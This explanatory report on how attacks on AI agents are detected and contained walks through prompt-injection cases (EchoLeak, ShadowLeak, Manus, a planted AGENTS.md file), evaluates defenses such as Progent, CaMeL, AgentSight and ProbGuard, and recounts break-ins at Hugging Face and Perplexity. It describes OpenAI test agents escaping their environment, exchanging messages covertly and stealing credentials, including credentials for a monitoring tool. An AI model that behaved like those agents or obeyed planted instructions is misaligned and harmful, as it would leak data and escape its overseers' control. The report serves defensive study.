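Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail and files and adding what it finds to a language model's input. In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak company data by sending one email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public reports. The last column of the table lists measures the paper proposes but doesn't test.

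| Step | Signal | Check in place | Possible earlier check |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside email arrives, worded as a business request to the employee | Instructions about confidential material from an unknown sender | A prompt-injection classifier, which passed the email | Labeling outside text so that the model treats it only as information |
| The employee asks a question, and Copilot's search retrieves the email along with internal files | Outside text and confidential data in the same input | None known | Using only internal sources unless the employee asks for others |
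| Copilot writes an answer that includes a web address with confidential data in it | An outside address in the answer | A link filter, which missed an alternative way of writing links | Allowing only approved addresses, however the model writes them |
| The chat window automatically loads an image from that address | A request that contains company data | A browser rule that allows only approved sites, including a Microsoft Teams service | A stricter list of approved sites |
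| The Teams service fetches the attacker's address, and the attacker's server records the data | A Microsoft service contacting an unknown site | None known | Letting the service fetch only addresses that carry a valid signature |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have noticed at most a broken image.

The email could sit in the mailbox for days before a question led Copilot to retrieve it, which would have left time for a slower, more careful check. Once Copilot had written its answer, the data leaked as soon as the browser loaded the image. No analyst could have responded to an alarm that quickly, so only an inline check would have helped at that stage.

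The earliest measures also limit users the most. For example, Copilot needs to read outside mail to tell an employee what a supplier said about a project. Restricting where the chat window can load images from would have limited users much less. Reddy and Gujral expect that restriction to stop the automatic leak, but expect a monitor that scans outgoing requests for private data to fail.

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft finished fixing it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The public learned of the flaw on June 11. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

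According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Customers would have had trouble checking this, because the browser sent the request to a Microsoft service that it also contacts in normal use.

A related flaw, ShadowLeak, could leave even less evidence for a customer to find. It affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. A hidden instruction in an email could make the agent collect data from the inbox and visit a web address containing that data. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request could be missing from both the user's browser and their company's telemetry, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out. Researchers also found this flaw, and there is no known campaign against real users.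 It was fixed in August 2025.

The programmer Simon Willison had already seen the same pattern in a dozen products. His *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacks any one of the three can't leak data this way, but one that reads and sends mail has all three by design.

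### Manus

Manus is an agent that can run code on a server and connect to its user's Gmail account. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*, published in October 2026, describes a test attack on it by Salt Labs, the research arm of a security vendor.

1. The researchers sent an email with a hidden instruction in plain text. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the owner. Salt Labs concluded that the agent had begun to follow it and that a separate safeguard had interrupted.
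2. They tried disguising the instruction, for example with a common encoding that the agent would have to decode by running a short program.
3. They sent a harmless piece of JavaScript written in an obscure notation. Manus apparently tried to decode the text, and ran the code in doing so.
4. Manus then warned its owner about the email.

The warning was correct, but it came after the email's code had run inside the agent's working environment. An owner who received the warning could still disconnect the Gmail account and look for damage. Those steps are much more useful after an attack that takes hours than after one that copies a password in a second.

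There were signs of an attack before the code ran. The email contained a block of characters that hardly any correspondent would write, and the agent had to use a tool to run it. Manus's safeguard evidently depended on recognizing dangerous content, which it couldn't do while the content was disguised. A rule that holds any code taken from an email until the owner approves it wouldn't depend on analyzing the code, but it would also interrupt an owner who wants the agent to run a colleague's script.

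Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty program and says attackers can no longer exploit it. TechRadar mentions no victims. Salt Labs concludes that companies need to inspect prompts and also control what an agent does across its tools. Security vendors have an interest in that conclusion, but both attacks support it.

### A file and a new address

Suppose the hidden instruction in the earlier email example is to send a file. The employee wants only a summary of the morning's messages, but after reading them, the assistant opens a contract in the company's files and calls the email tool to send it to an address the company has never used.

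A monitor of actions can work without finding the hidden instruction. It can restrict the assistant before the assistant reads anything, react when the assistant opens the contract, check the call to the sending tool, or examine the records after the message is sent. Researchers have built systems for each of these points.

Training the model to ignore such instructions also helps, but a persistent attacker can still succeed. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently.

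### Checking each tool call against a policy

The most direct approach puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. Before each call runs, ordinary software compares the tool name and arguments with a policy. For a request to summarize mail, the policy might allow the tools that read and search messages but block the one that sends them. In the example, the software blocks the call that would send the contract. It doesn't interpret the hidden instruction, however persuasive the wording is.

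The idea comes from the 1970s, when security researchers called such a checkpoint a reference monitor. A reference monitor has to check every action, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. EchoLeak shows why it has to check every action. Copilot leaked the data by displaying an answer, so a monitor would have missed the leak if it checked only tool calls and didn't treat loading an image as an action.

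Progent, one of the best-known systems of this kind, has a language model write a policy for each request and update it as the task proceeds. Its developers reported that Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the test environment that Liu also used for text detectors.

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which builds tools of this kind, repeated the test with a small open model. The results below are averages over three runs, with attacks present throughout.

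| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, no defense | Attacks that succeeded, Progent | Tasks completed, no defense | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |

Progent stopped most attacks without reducing the agent's performance on banking tasks, but it made the agent fail about half of the other tasks it could otherwise complete. It brought no security benefit in the office tasks, where the weak model ignored the hidden instructions even without Progent, perhaps because most of those tasks only involved reading and reporting.

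The defended agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task. If an agent normally makes six two-second calls, and the extra calls run one after another, a 12-second task would take three minutes. Nearly all of the added time comes from writing and updating policies. A company that writes fixed rules by hand avoids this delay but has to foresee what its employees will ask for.

Narisetty and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a routine, authorized step to get the model that writes Progent's policies to permit it. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. This is weaker evidence for Progent than it seems, because the politer wording probably also made the agent less likely to obey. The test covered only eight user tasks in each group.

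*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more encouraging results, tested ten defenses on five models. Its automated attacker rewrites its text over six rounds, learning only whether each version succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, the attacker's success rate was 52.4% with no defense, 28.0% against the text classifier PIGuard and 7.7% against Progent. When there was no attack, Progent lowered the task completion rate by at most 7 percentage points. The loss was much larger in the LaunchSafe test, possibly because that test used a small model, which had to write the policies as well as do the tasks.

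A policy that only lists permitted tools can't prevent the misuse of a tool it permits. If the employee had asked the assistant to answer a message, the policy would have to allow sending mail, and an attacker could then get the assistant to send the contract in a plausible email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes this point about systems that grant or deny access to email as a whole. To catch such a message, the monitor has to track where the address and the attachment came from.

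### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, records the origin of every piece of data an agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL divides the work.

One language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model extracts information from untrusted text, such as emails, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools. This software labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks the labels against a policy before each tool call.

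To summarize mail, the program would fetch the messages, have the second model summarize them, and display the result. The hidden instruction reaches only the second model, which can write a strange summary but can't add a step that opens a contract or sends mail. CaMeL therefore prevents this attack without having to detect it, before the assistant reads any messages.

A different request shows what the labels are for. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to send the contract to the address in Anna's message. The program now has to contain a sending step, and an attacker who can get text into the messages may be able to change the address. Nikolaou and colleagues rank origins by how far the system trusts them. With numbers added for illustration, the program's own text is 0, the user's request is 1, the output of an outside source is 2, and anything the second model extracts is 3. A value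 computed from several others takes the highest number among them:

label(y) = max(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ)).

The extracted address gets the label 3. If the policy requires a recipient labeled 0 or 1, the software refuses to send the contract. The method depends on data labels that Dorothy Denning and other computer scientists developed in the 1970s. Denning later wrote the 1987 paper on intrusion detection.

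Anna's real address also gets a 3, because the label shows only that the address came from an email, whether or not an attacker changed it. CaMeL can ask the employee to approve the recipient, but people who approve many harmless requests tend to stop reading them. An attacker can also choose an address that looks right.

CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack within the scope of its design succeeded. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Token use is a more direct measure of cost than of delay, but an agent that reads and writes more text usually takes longer.

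Later tests confirm CaMeL's protection but find a larger loss in task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, however, CaMeL was the most effective defense overall but reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL reduced successful attacks from 17.5% to 2.5% on a set of newly generated cases, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, which filters text, let 7.5% of attacks through and completed 90% of tasks. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the two defenses may differ by only two successful attacks, but the difference in completed tasks is far too large to be chance.

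Some of the loss may come from poor documentation. An ordinary agent can look at a tool's output and then decide how to use it, but CaMeL has to write its program before it sees the output. If the calendar tool's description doesn't specify what a calendar entry looks like, the program can't pick out the date. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed complete descriptions of every tool's output to do reasonably well. The paper treats writing these descriptions as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

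Better documentation won't help with tasks where outside text has to determine what happens next. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of a user who wants the assistant to read an email and, if it's a meeting request, add the meeting to the calendar. They consider such tasks the deepest open problem for this approach.

Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much they leave to outside content and found that attacks succeeded most often on the most open-ended ones. Against GPT-4o-mini with no defense, the standard attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when a request left the whole action open, such as doing everything on an online to-do list. For the two more specific categories, the rates were 43.3% and 63.9%. Progent and two similar systems kept the success rate at or below 11% in every category. On many of the open-ended tasks, Progent did so by allowing only read-only tools, which also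 prevents the assistant from doing the items on the list.

CaMeL also doesn't protect the text of an answer. In the original example, the attacker could have the second model write a summary saying that a supplier's bank details have changed. The employee may then make the payment personally, without any tool call. CaMeL's developers excluded this kind of harm from its goals. They also showed two ways data could leak indirectly, for instance through whether an error occurs.

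CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs, so it may refuse the last step of a task after carrying out all the others. Nikolaou and colleagues extended it to check the whole program before any tool runs. Their checker treats the program as a set of states and follows every path through them, looking for one that breaks a rule, such as sending a message to an untrusted recipient. If it finds one, it describes the path to the planning model, which can try again. The checker simplifies loops so that it covers every real path but also some impossible ones, so it will sometimes reject a safe program.

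### Comparing the model's replies with the computer's records

An agent that writes software may need to run almost any command, which makes it hard to list permitted actions in advance. AgentSight, an open-source tool, lets the agent work and records what it does. The paper *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) explains that an agent's own log may show only that it ran a script successfully. The operating system records which files the script opened and where it sent data, but not why.

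AgentSight collects both kinds of evidence without relying on the agent's log. It reads the messages between the agent and its language model at the point where the computer encrypts and decrypts them, and it records new processes, opened files and network connections. It links the messages to these actions by tracing each process back to the agent that started it, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's reply, and matching file names, commands and web addresses in the reply with those in the system's records.

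If the mail assistant ran on the employee's computer, AgentSight would record the request for a summary, the model's reply naming the contract, and the opening of that file a moment later. A second language model checks whether the actions in the combined record fit the request, which they clearly don't in this case.

Zheng and colleagues tested this with a coding agent told to download and build a program. The program's instructions sent the agent to a web page. A hidden prompt on that page made the agent read a system file of user accounts and send it to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model gave the record a high attack score.

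By then the file had gone. The second model works separately from the agent because its analysis is slow and expensive, so AgentSight can detect an attack but doesn't block it. The Manus owner was in the same position. AgentSight's record is much more useful for diagnosis than a bare warning, though, because it connects the web page to the command and the command to the file.

AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by 0.4% to 4.9%, or about 0.3 to 4.4 seconds. It doesn't intervene, so it doesn't break any tasks. A single staged attack can't show how often the second model would wrongly flag an agent, and the earlier results for judge models suggest that this could happen often. AgentSight also has to run on the same computer as the agent, so a company couldn't have used it against EchoLeak or ShadowLeak.

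### Predicting a violation from the steps so far

A monitor could also intervene when the assistant opens the contract, if that step often leads to trouble. ProbGuard (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), formerly Pro2Guard, estimates the chance of trouble from earlier runs. It describes each moment of a run by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another and uses the counts to estimate probabilities. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 steps from a given state, or 16.8%.

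A person defines which states are unsafe. The probability of staying safe from a state s is then the average of the probabilities for the states that can follow it, weighted by how likely each one is:

P_safe(s) = Σ P(s′ | s) × P_safe(s′),

where P_safe is 0 for an unsafe state and 1 for a run that has ended safely. The monitor intervenes when P_safe falls below a threshold θ.

In an invented example, the mail assistant reads outside mail, then finishes its task 90% of the time and opens a confidential file 10% of the time. After opening a file, it finishes safely 80% of the time and sends the file to a new address 20% of the time. P_safe is therefore 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 before the assistant opens a file and 0.80 afterward. With θ at 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the assistant opens the file, before it tries to send anything, but it also interrupts four harmless sessions for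 every harmful one.

ProbGuard can respond by stopping the agent or by adding a warning to the model's input. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested both on a simulated household robot.

| Response | θ | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
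| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented nearly all unsafe outcomes, mostly by keeping the robot from completing its task. About 87% of runs ended with no accident and no completed task. Warning the model worked much better when the robot had made an honest mistake. But after a prompt injection, the warning goes to a model already following the attacker's instructions.

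ProbGuard had a similar problem in the driving tests. With θ set to 0.3, it raised no false alarms and warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead, but in one scenario the warning came only 0.01 seconds ahead. The longest warning, 38.7 seconds, required setting θ to 0.7, and at that setting ProbGuard also raised an alarm on every safe drive.

Speed isn't the obstacle, because ProbGuard can calculate all the probabilities in advance. Calculating one takes about 430 milliseconds, but doing it in advance cuts the delay to less than 50 milliseconds per decision for the robot. In the driving tests, the delay was about 100 milliseconds.

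A bigger concern is that past runs may not predict an attack. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested ProbGuard on accidents and traffic violations, which follow from the agent's usual behavior, whereas a prompt injection changes that behavior. If the assistant opened a confidential file 100 times in past runs and never sent one to a new address, the uncorrected estimate of the risk is zero. ProbGuard can correct for small samples by adding one to the count for each possible next state. With four possible next states, the estimate becomes 1/104, or about 1%. P_safe would then be about 0.99, so a threshold of 0.9 would never trigger an alarm. Developers could include simulated attacks in the training runs, but the probabilities would then depend on how many they included.

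### A planted file on a customer's computer

EchoLeak and the Manus attack were demonstrations, but there is some evidence that criminals have started trying such attacks. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security reported finding a file of malicious instructions for AI agents on a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. The company says it stopped the attack before it did any meaningful damage.

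The file was named AGENTS.md, and coding agents treat files with that name as standing instructions for a project. It was in the Downloads folder and looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for the agent to install a malicious software package and send out session tokens, which let someone use an account without the password. Forever Security couldn't establish how the file got there but suspects that a hacked website made the browser download it, which a site can do without the user's permission. The company reproduced the attack with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

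This is one vendor's account of one customer, so it shows that somebody has tried such an attack but not how common such attacks are. The package was about two years old and came from an earlier campaign, which suggests the attackers had added a new way to deliver existing malware.

Conventional tools have a reasonable chance of detecting this kind of attack, because it ends with malware on the computer. Requiring approval before an agent installs new software could stop it earlier. Forever Security recommends keeping such approvals and sandboxes on, and not starting an agent in the Downloads folder. It also advises replacing any token that may have leaked, because anyone who holds it has a live session.

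Tracking the origin of data would help only if the system labeled the AGENTS.md file correctly. Agents follow this file because a developer normally writes it, so a designer might reasonably label it as trusted, like the user's own request. Forever Security says there is no bug for OpenAI or Anthropic to fix, since the agents are supposed to follow the file. Narisetty and colleagues warn that every labeling system depends on someone getting the first label right, and that the systems they surveyed specify too little about how to do it. In this case, the right label depended on whether a developer or a website had put the file in the folder, which Forever Security couldn't determine even after investigating.

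## Break-ins at Hugging Face and Perplexity

The planted AGENTS.md file was meant to cause an ordinary malware infection. AI companies also suffer break-ins that use only conventional routes, through leaked passwords, exposed servers and flawed software. Three incidents in 2026 tested conventional detection more fairly than the attacks on models did, because the attackers left the kinds of traces that network and host sensors record. AI agents carried out two of these attacks, which makes it harder to raise an alarm in time.

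### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process uploaded datasets, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well two of its models could find and exploit software flaws, according to its technical report on the incident. Without anyone at OpenAI intending it, the agents got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face for the answers to their test.

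Hugging Face knew none of this when it noticed the intrusion. It collects security telemetry from its systems and uses a language model to separate real signals from daily noise. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), several signals taken together revealed the compromise. The disclosure, published on Thursday, July 16, dates the detection only to earlier that week, which probably means Monday, July 13. The agents had run their first command on one of the servers on Saturday at 16:07 UTC. The table shows how far they had got by various times after that.

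| Time since the first command | What the agents had done |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 51 minutes | Run commands on several servers and collected cloud credentials |
| 3 hours 25 minutes | Found a private key for the company's code repositories |
| 4 hours 11 minutes | Taken a key to the company's private network |
| Under 13 hours | Gained administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together) |
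| 32 hours 43 minutes | Downloaded private source code |
| 46 hours 7 minutes | Carried out the last action that Hugging Face recovered |

Some data had leaked even earlier, at 04:38 on Saturday, when one server returned its own configuration, including credentials. Within 26 minutes, an agent had shared the credentials with the others. Counting from that point, the agents were active inside for about two and a half days.

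Hugging Face says it has improved its alerting so that a serious signal now pages a responder within minutes, on any day of the week. This suggests that responders had not seen some signals until after the weekend. If so, the sensors and the language model worked, and the delay came at the last step, getting a person to look.

The compromised servers fetched their instructions from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own website, so this traffic was well hidden from network sensors because it didn't go to an unfamiliar address. But each server checked for new instructions every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. A simple count of how often a server requests the same file, in the style of Denning's 1987 model, could have detected this.

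Once Hugging Face responded, the usual containment methods worked. It fixed the flaws that had let a dataset run code, rebuilt the compromised servers and revoked the stolen credentials. It also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. One agent had altered a private code repository and proposed a change to it, according to OpenAI, but the change never reached the running service.

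### Working out what the agents did

Hugging Face then had to reconstruct the attack. It first sent the attacker's commands to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an incident responder from an attacker, a mistake that activation probes also make. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

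Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its count of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. The busiest day was Saturday, with 7,677 actions, or one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The total includes steps the agents took on other companies' systems before they reached Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's own sensors could not have detected them all.

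Another reason the count is so complete is that the agents left logs on an outside computer they had been using. Hugging Face matched these logs with its own records from the dataset servers. An attacker who deleted such logs would have left much less evidence.

The reconstruction showed what had happened but not who was responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face still didn't know which model had powered the agents. It found out on July 20, when OpenAI discovered Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Both investigations had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. As with the distillation campaigns, investigators identified the source from accounts and infrastructure.

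### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI's monitoring had produced several early signals before its agents reached Hugging Face. The company acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages through a shared server and reaching the internet without permission | Its report describes no response |
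| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for ways into other machines | Traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue |
| July 5 | An alert after an outage led responders to find that agents had taken administrator control of the shared server | Took the server offline, revoked credentials, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Began stopping the tests five and a half hours later |

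The June alarm was a true positive, and it came two weeks before the agents ran anything at Hugging Face. The responders correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines, but they wrongly decided that this didn't call for stopping the test. The mistake was understandable because a port sweep during a hacking test looks like part of the test. The July 5 response went further, but the leaders of incident response still didn't grasp the importance of the messages between agents. The agents were back on the internet by July 8.

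After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alarm that finally prompted a full response came on July 19 and concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, which had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

That alarm came at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43 the agents had stolen more credentials and used them to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after one agent solved its assigned challenge.

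OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning its models write out before they act, and the monitoring now covers training and tests of its leading models. The company says the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. But an earlier page would have helped only if the responders had acted on it, and they had already received two alarms in time to act.

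A change to the rules may therefore matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. If the responders can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Under that rule, responders who were unsure about the June test would have stopped it. An hour after the first command at Hugging Face, the agents had not yet spread to several servers, though they had already shared the first credentials. The rule will also interrupt some harmless research, and how often depends on the false positive rate, which OpenAI doesn't give.

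### Two weeks of probing at Perplexity

In late October 2026, someone used an autonomous agent to attack Perplexity, an AI search company. The goal was to steal credentials for Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers leading models from several developers. A thief with such credentials can use those models at the victim's expense and under the victim's name. The operator's instructions showed which two models they wanted but not why, according to NDTV Profit's *'13 Minutes, 48,000 Requests'* (2026).

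Stolen access would also get around much of model providers' monitoring, because requests made with Perplexity's credentials would have appeared to come from an established customer that already sends a lot of traffic. The victim might not notice the theft until it sees its bill.

The attacker opened a handful of throwaway accounts and at first sent few requests. According to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026), the agent switched to sweeping Perplexity's website on November 2, sending about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Perplexity's own agent platform flagged the pattern in the application logs and alerted the security team. The requests averaged about 62 a second, so the article's figure of more than 200 a second is presumably a brief peak. Two more bursts followed the next day.

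Perplexity says its AI product raised the alarm, but much simpler software probably could have done so too. Infobae's *Un programa de IA atacó a Perplexity durante dos semanas* (2026) reports that the sweep covered about 28,000 guessed addresses, and that addresses that didn't exist returned an error. A sudden surge in requests for nonexistent pages is easy to count. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Powered Attacker Bombards Perplexity with Thousands of Requests* dates the detection to November 2, so the quiet probing in late October seems to have gone unnoticed.

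Connecting the accounts was harder because the agent switched to a new one when it hit a rate limit. Over the campaign, it used more than 40 accounts and about 290 internet addresses. If the big sweep had been spread evenly over 290 addresses, each would have sent about 13 requests a minute, a rate a busy user might also reach. Perplexity grouped the accounts by their addresses, their email domains, and the outside servers that their probes pointed to. The detector PRADA could not have grouped them, because it examined each client separately.

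Perplexity's security controls, rather than the alarm, protected its data, and they would have worked even if nobody had been reading the logs. The agent tried to make a link-fetching feature request internal addresses that provide cloud credentials, but a check on outgoing addresses blocked every attempt. Other checks blocked requests for administrator rights and for other users' data. The agent also made 3,681 guesses at the names of secret files in cloud storage over 14 hours, and all of them failed. During the response, Perplexity tightened its network restrictions and blocked some services the attacker relied on. It also had its agent platform review the attacker's activity at regular intervals for more than five days. The probing ended between November 6 and 8.

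On November 4, Perplexity scanned a server that several of the probes pointed to and found more than 10,000 of the attacker's files open to anyone. The files showed that the attacker was using Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents for security testing, and that two other companies were under attack then. Perplexity warned both the same day.

The agent had got much further at those companies, which Perplexity didn't name. At one, it found a customer's credential that had been deleted from the current code but remained in the repository's history and still worked. The agent used it to take control of the customer's workspace and obtain temporary cloud credentials, which had no permission to use Bedrock. At the other, it logged in to an exposed management interface on a demonstration system and installed a program that ran its commands. Over 15 hours, that program contacted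 the attacker about 1,000 times and collected stored passwords and other secrets. Attempts to reach Bedrock from there failed too.

These details come mostly from the agent's own notes, and Perplexity warns that agents can misread a reply or exaggerate their success. The server was probably only part of a larger operation, so there may have been other victims.

### A poisoned package

Attackers can also reach a company through software the company installs on purpose. LiteLLM is a widely used open-source library that lets a program call models from many providers in the same way, so machines that run it often hold the keys to several model accounts. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public site where Python programmers download packages. The malware stole credentials and spread through clusters of servers, according to FutureSearch (2026),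 which first reported the malware to PyPI.

The second malicious version appeared at 10:52 UTC, and FutureSearch discovered it at 11:48, according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*. FutureSearch found the malware because a bug made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. While FutureSearch was trying to warn people, the attackers flooded the public discussion with spam and used a maintainer's hijacked account to close it. PyPI blocked all downloads of the package at 13:38, two hours and 46 minutes after the second version came out. Without the bug, the malicious versions would probably have stayed up longer.

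According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM's maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran automatically whenever they built a new release. Users of the official packaged version of LiteLLM's server were not affected, because it installs fixed versions of its components instead of the newest ones. This protected them without anyone having to notice the attack. The maintainers released a clean version on March 30, built by a new system with stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

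### How fast attackers act and people respond

In the five minutes an analyst might take to check an alarm, Perplexity's attacker could have made about 18,500 more requests at the average rate of the big sweep. People can't review requests one by one at that speed, but a rate limit or an authorization check can refuse thousands of them automatically.

Breaking in and moving through a network takes much longer than sending requests. The agents at Hugging Face needed almost two hours to go from one server to several and most of a day to reach several clusters. In one of the campaigns Perplexity uncovered, the agent set itself 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours, about one every four minutes, with up to 14 running at once. It also marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends and later built new attempts on 19 of them. It had an advantage over a human intruder because it could work through the night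 and follow several leads at once. Defenders still have some hours to respond to an alarm, if it reaches someone who is awake and authorized to shut systems down.

The longest delays in these incidents came from people. OpenAI began stopping the tests 22 days after the June port sweep, and the attack at Hugging Face ran through a weekend. Faster detectors would not have shortened either delay much. Automation can help after an alarm. Hugging Face used it to analyze its logs in hours, and OpenAI is building a way to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't answer. In EchoLeak, a person had no time to respond once Copilot had written its answer.

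### Whether ordinary attacks matter more

Many security practitioners argue that companies should worry about ordinary attacks on their AI systems before mathematical attacks on the models, and these incidents support that view. The attackers used leaked credentials, exposed interfaces and software flaws, which gave them far more than an altered image or a cleverly worded prompt would have. An attacker may need hundreds of queries to get one wrong label from an image classifier, while a working Bedrock key would have let its holder use the whole model immediately.

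The older survey by Grosse and colleagues is consistent with this, since twice as many people described ordinary attacks on their AI systems as described attacks on the model itself.

If the attacks use ordinary techniques, much of the defense can be ordinary too. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that the agents at Hugging Face used known techniques with new speed and autonomy. It recommends familiar measures, such as giving each program only the permissions it needs, using credentials that expire quickly, and watching for programs' accounts that behave like a very fast person. The security vendor Elastic says its existing rules already look for the kinds of behavior seen in the attack. That is plausible, but Elastic sells those rules and matched them to the attack afterwards. Hugging Face also had telemetry and working detection,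 yet the agents were still able to operate over the weekend.

The main objection is that counts of known incidents favor attacks that conventional tools can detect, and those tools miss attacks that arrive through permitted inputs. An attacker using a stolen key leaves failed logins, new processes and odd connections, while a prompt injection may leave only an ordinary email, as EchoLeak did. The survey by Grosse and colleagues has the same bias.

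Perplexity's browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent. Researchers at Zenity Labs found that a malicious calendar invitation could make the agent copy files from the user's computer and steal credentials from a password manager, with no action by the user. The OECD incident database entry *Zero-Click Prompt Injection in Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Enables Credential Theft* (2026) adds that some weaknesses remained after the patches because of default settings. The researchers' demonstration doesn't show that criminals were using the attack. The address validation and authorization checks on Perplexity's servers, which later refused tens of thousands of hostile requests, couldn't have stopped it, because the agent was acting on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

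The Hugging Face attack also began with a permitted input, since anyone may upload a dataset. Conventional tools could detect it because the dataset made a server run commands and read secrets, which processing a dataset shouldn't involve. A hijacked assistant that reads a file and sends a message is harder to detect, because both actions are part of its normal job. The attacker may still have to do something more detectable later, however. For example, a password stolen through a calendar invitation is of little use until someone logs in with it, and conventional tools record logins from unfamiliar machines.

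## From alarm to containment in European law and response guides

A company that notices a login with a stolen password can lock the account and issue a new password. The response to a manipulated model is much less settled. A European law will soon require some companies to plan that response, and several voluntary guides describe what it might include. Both the law and the guides rest on the assumption that defenders can isolate and repair the affected part of a system.

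### The duty in Article 15(5)

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The cybersecurity rule in Article 15 requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorized third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Paragraph 5 adds that they must include, where appropriate, measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks.

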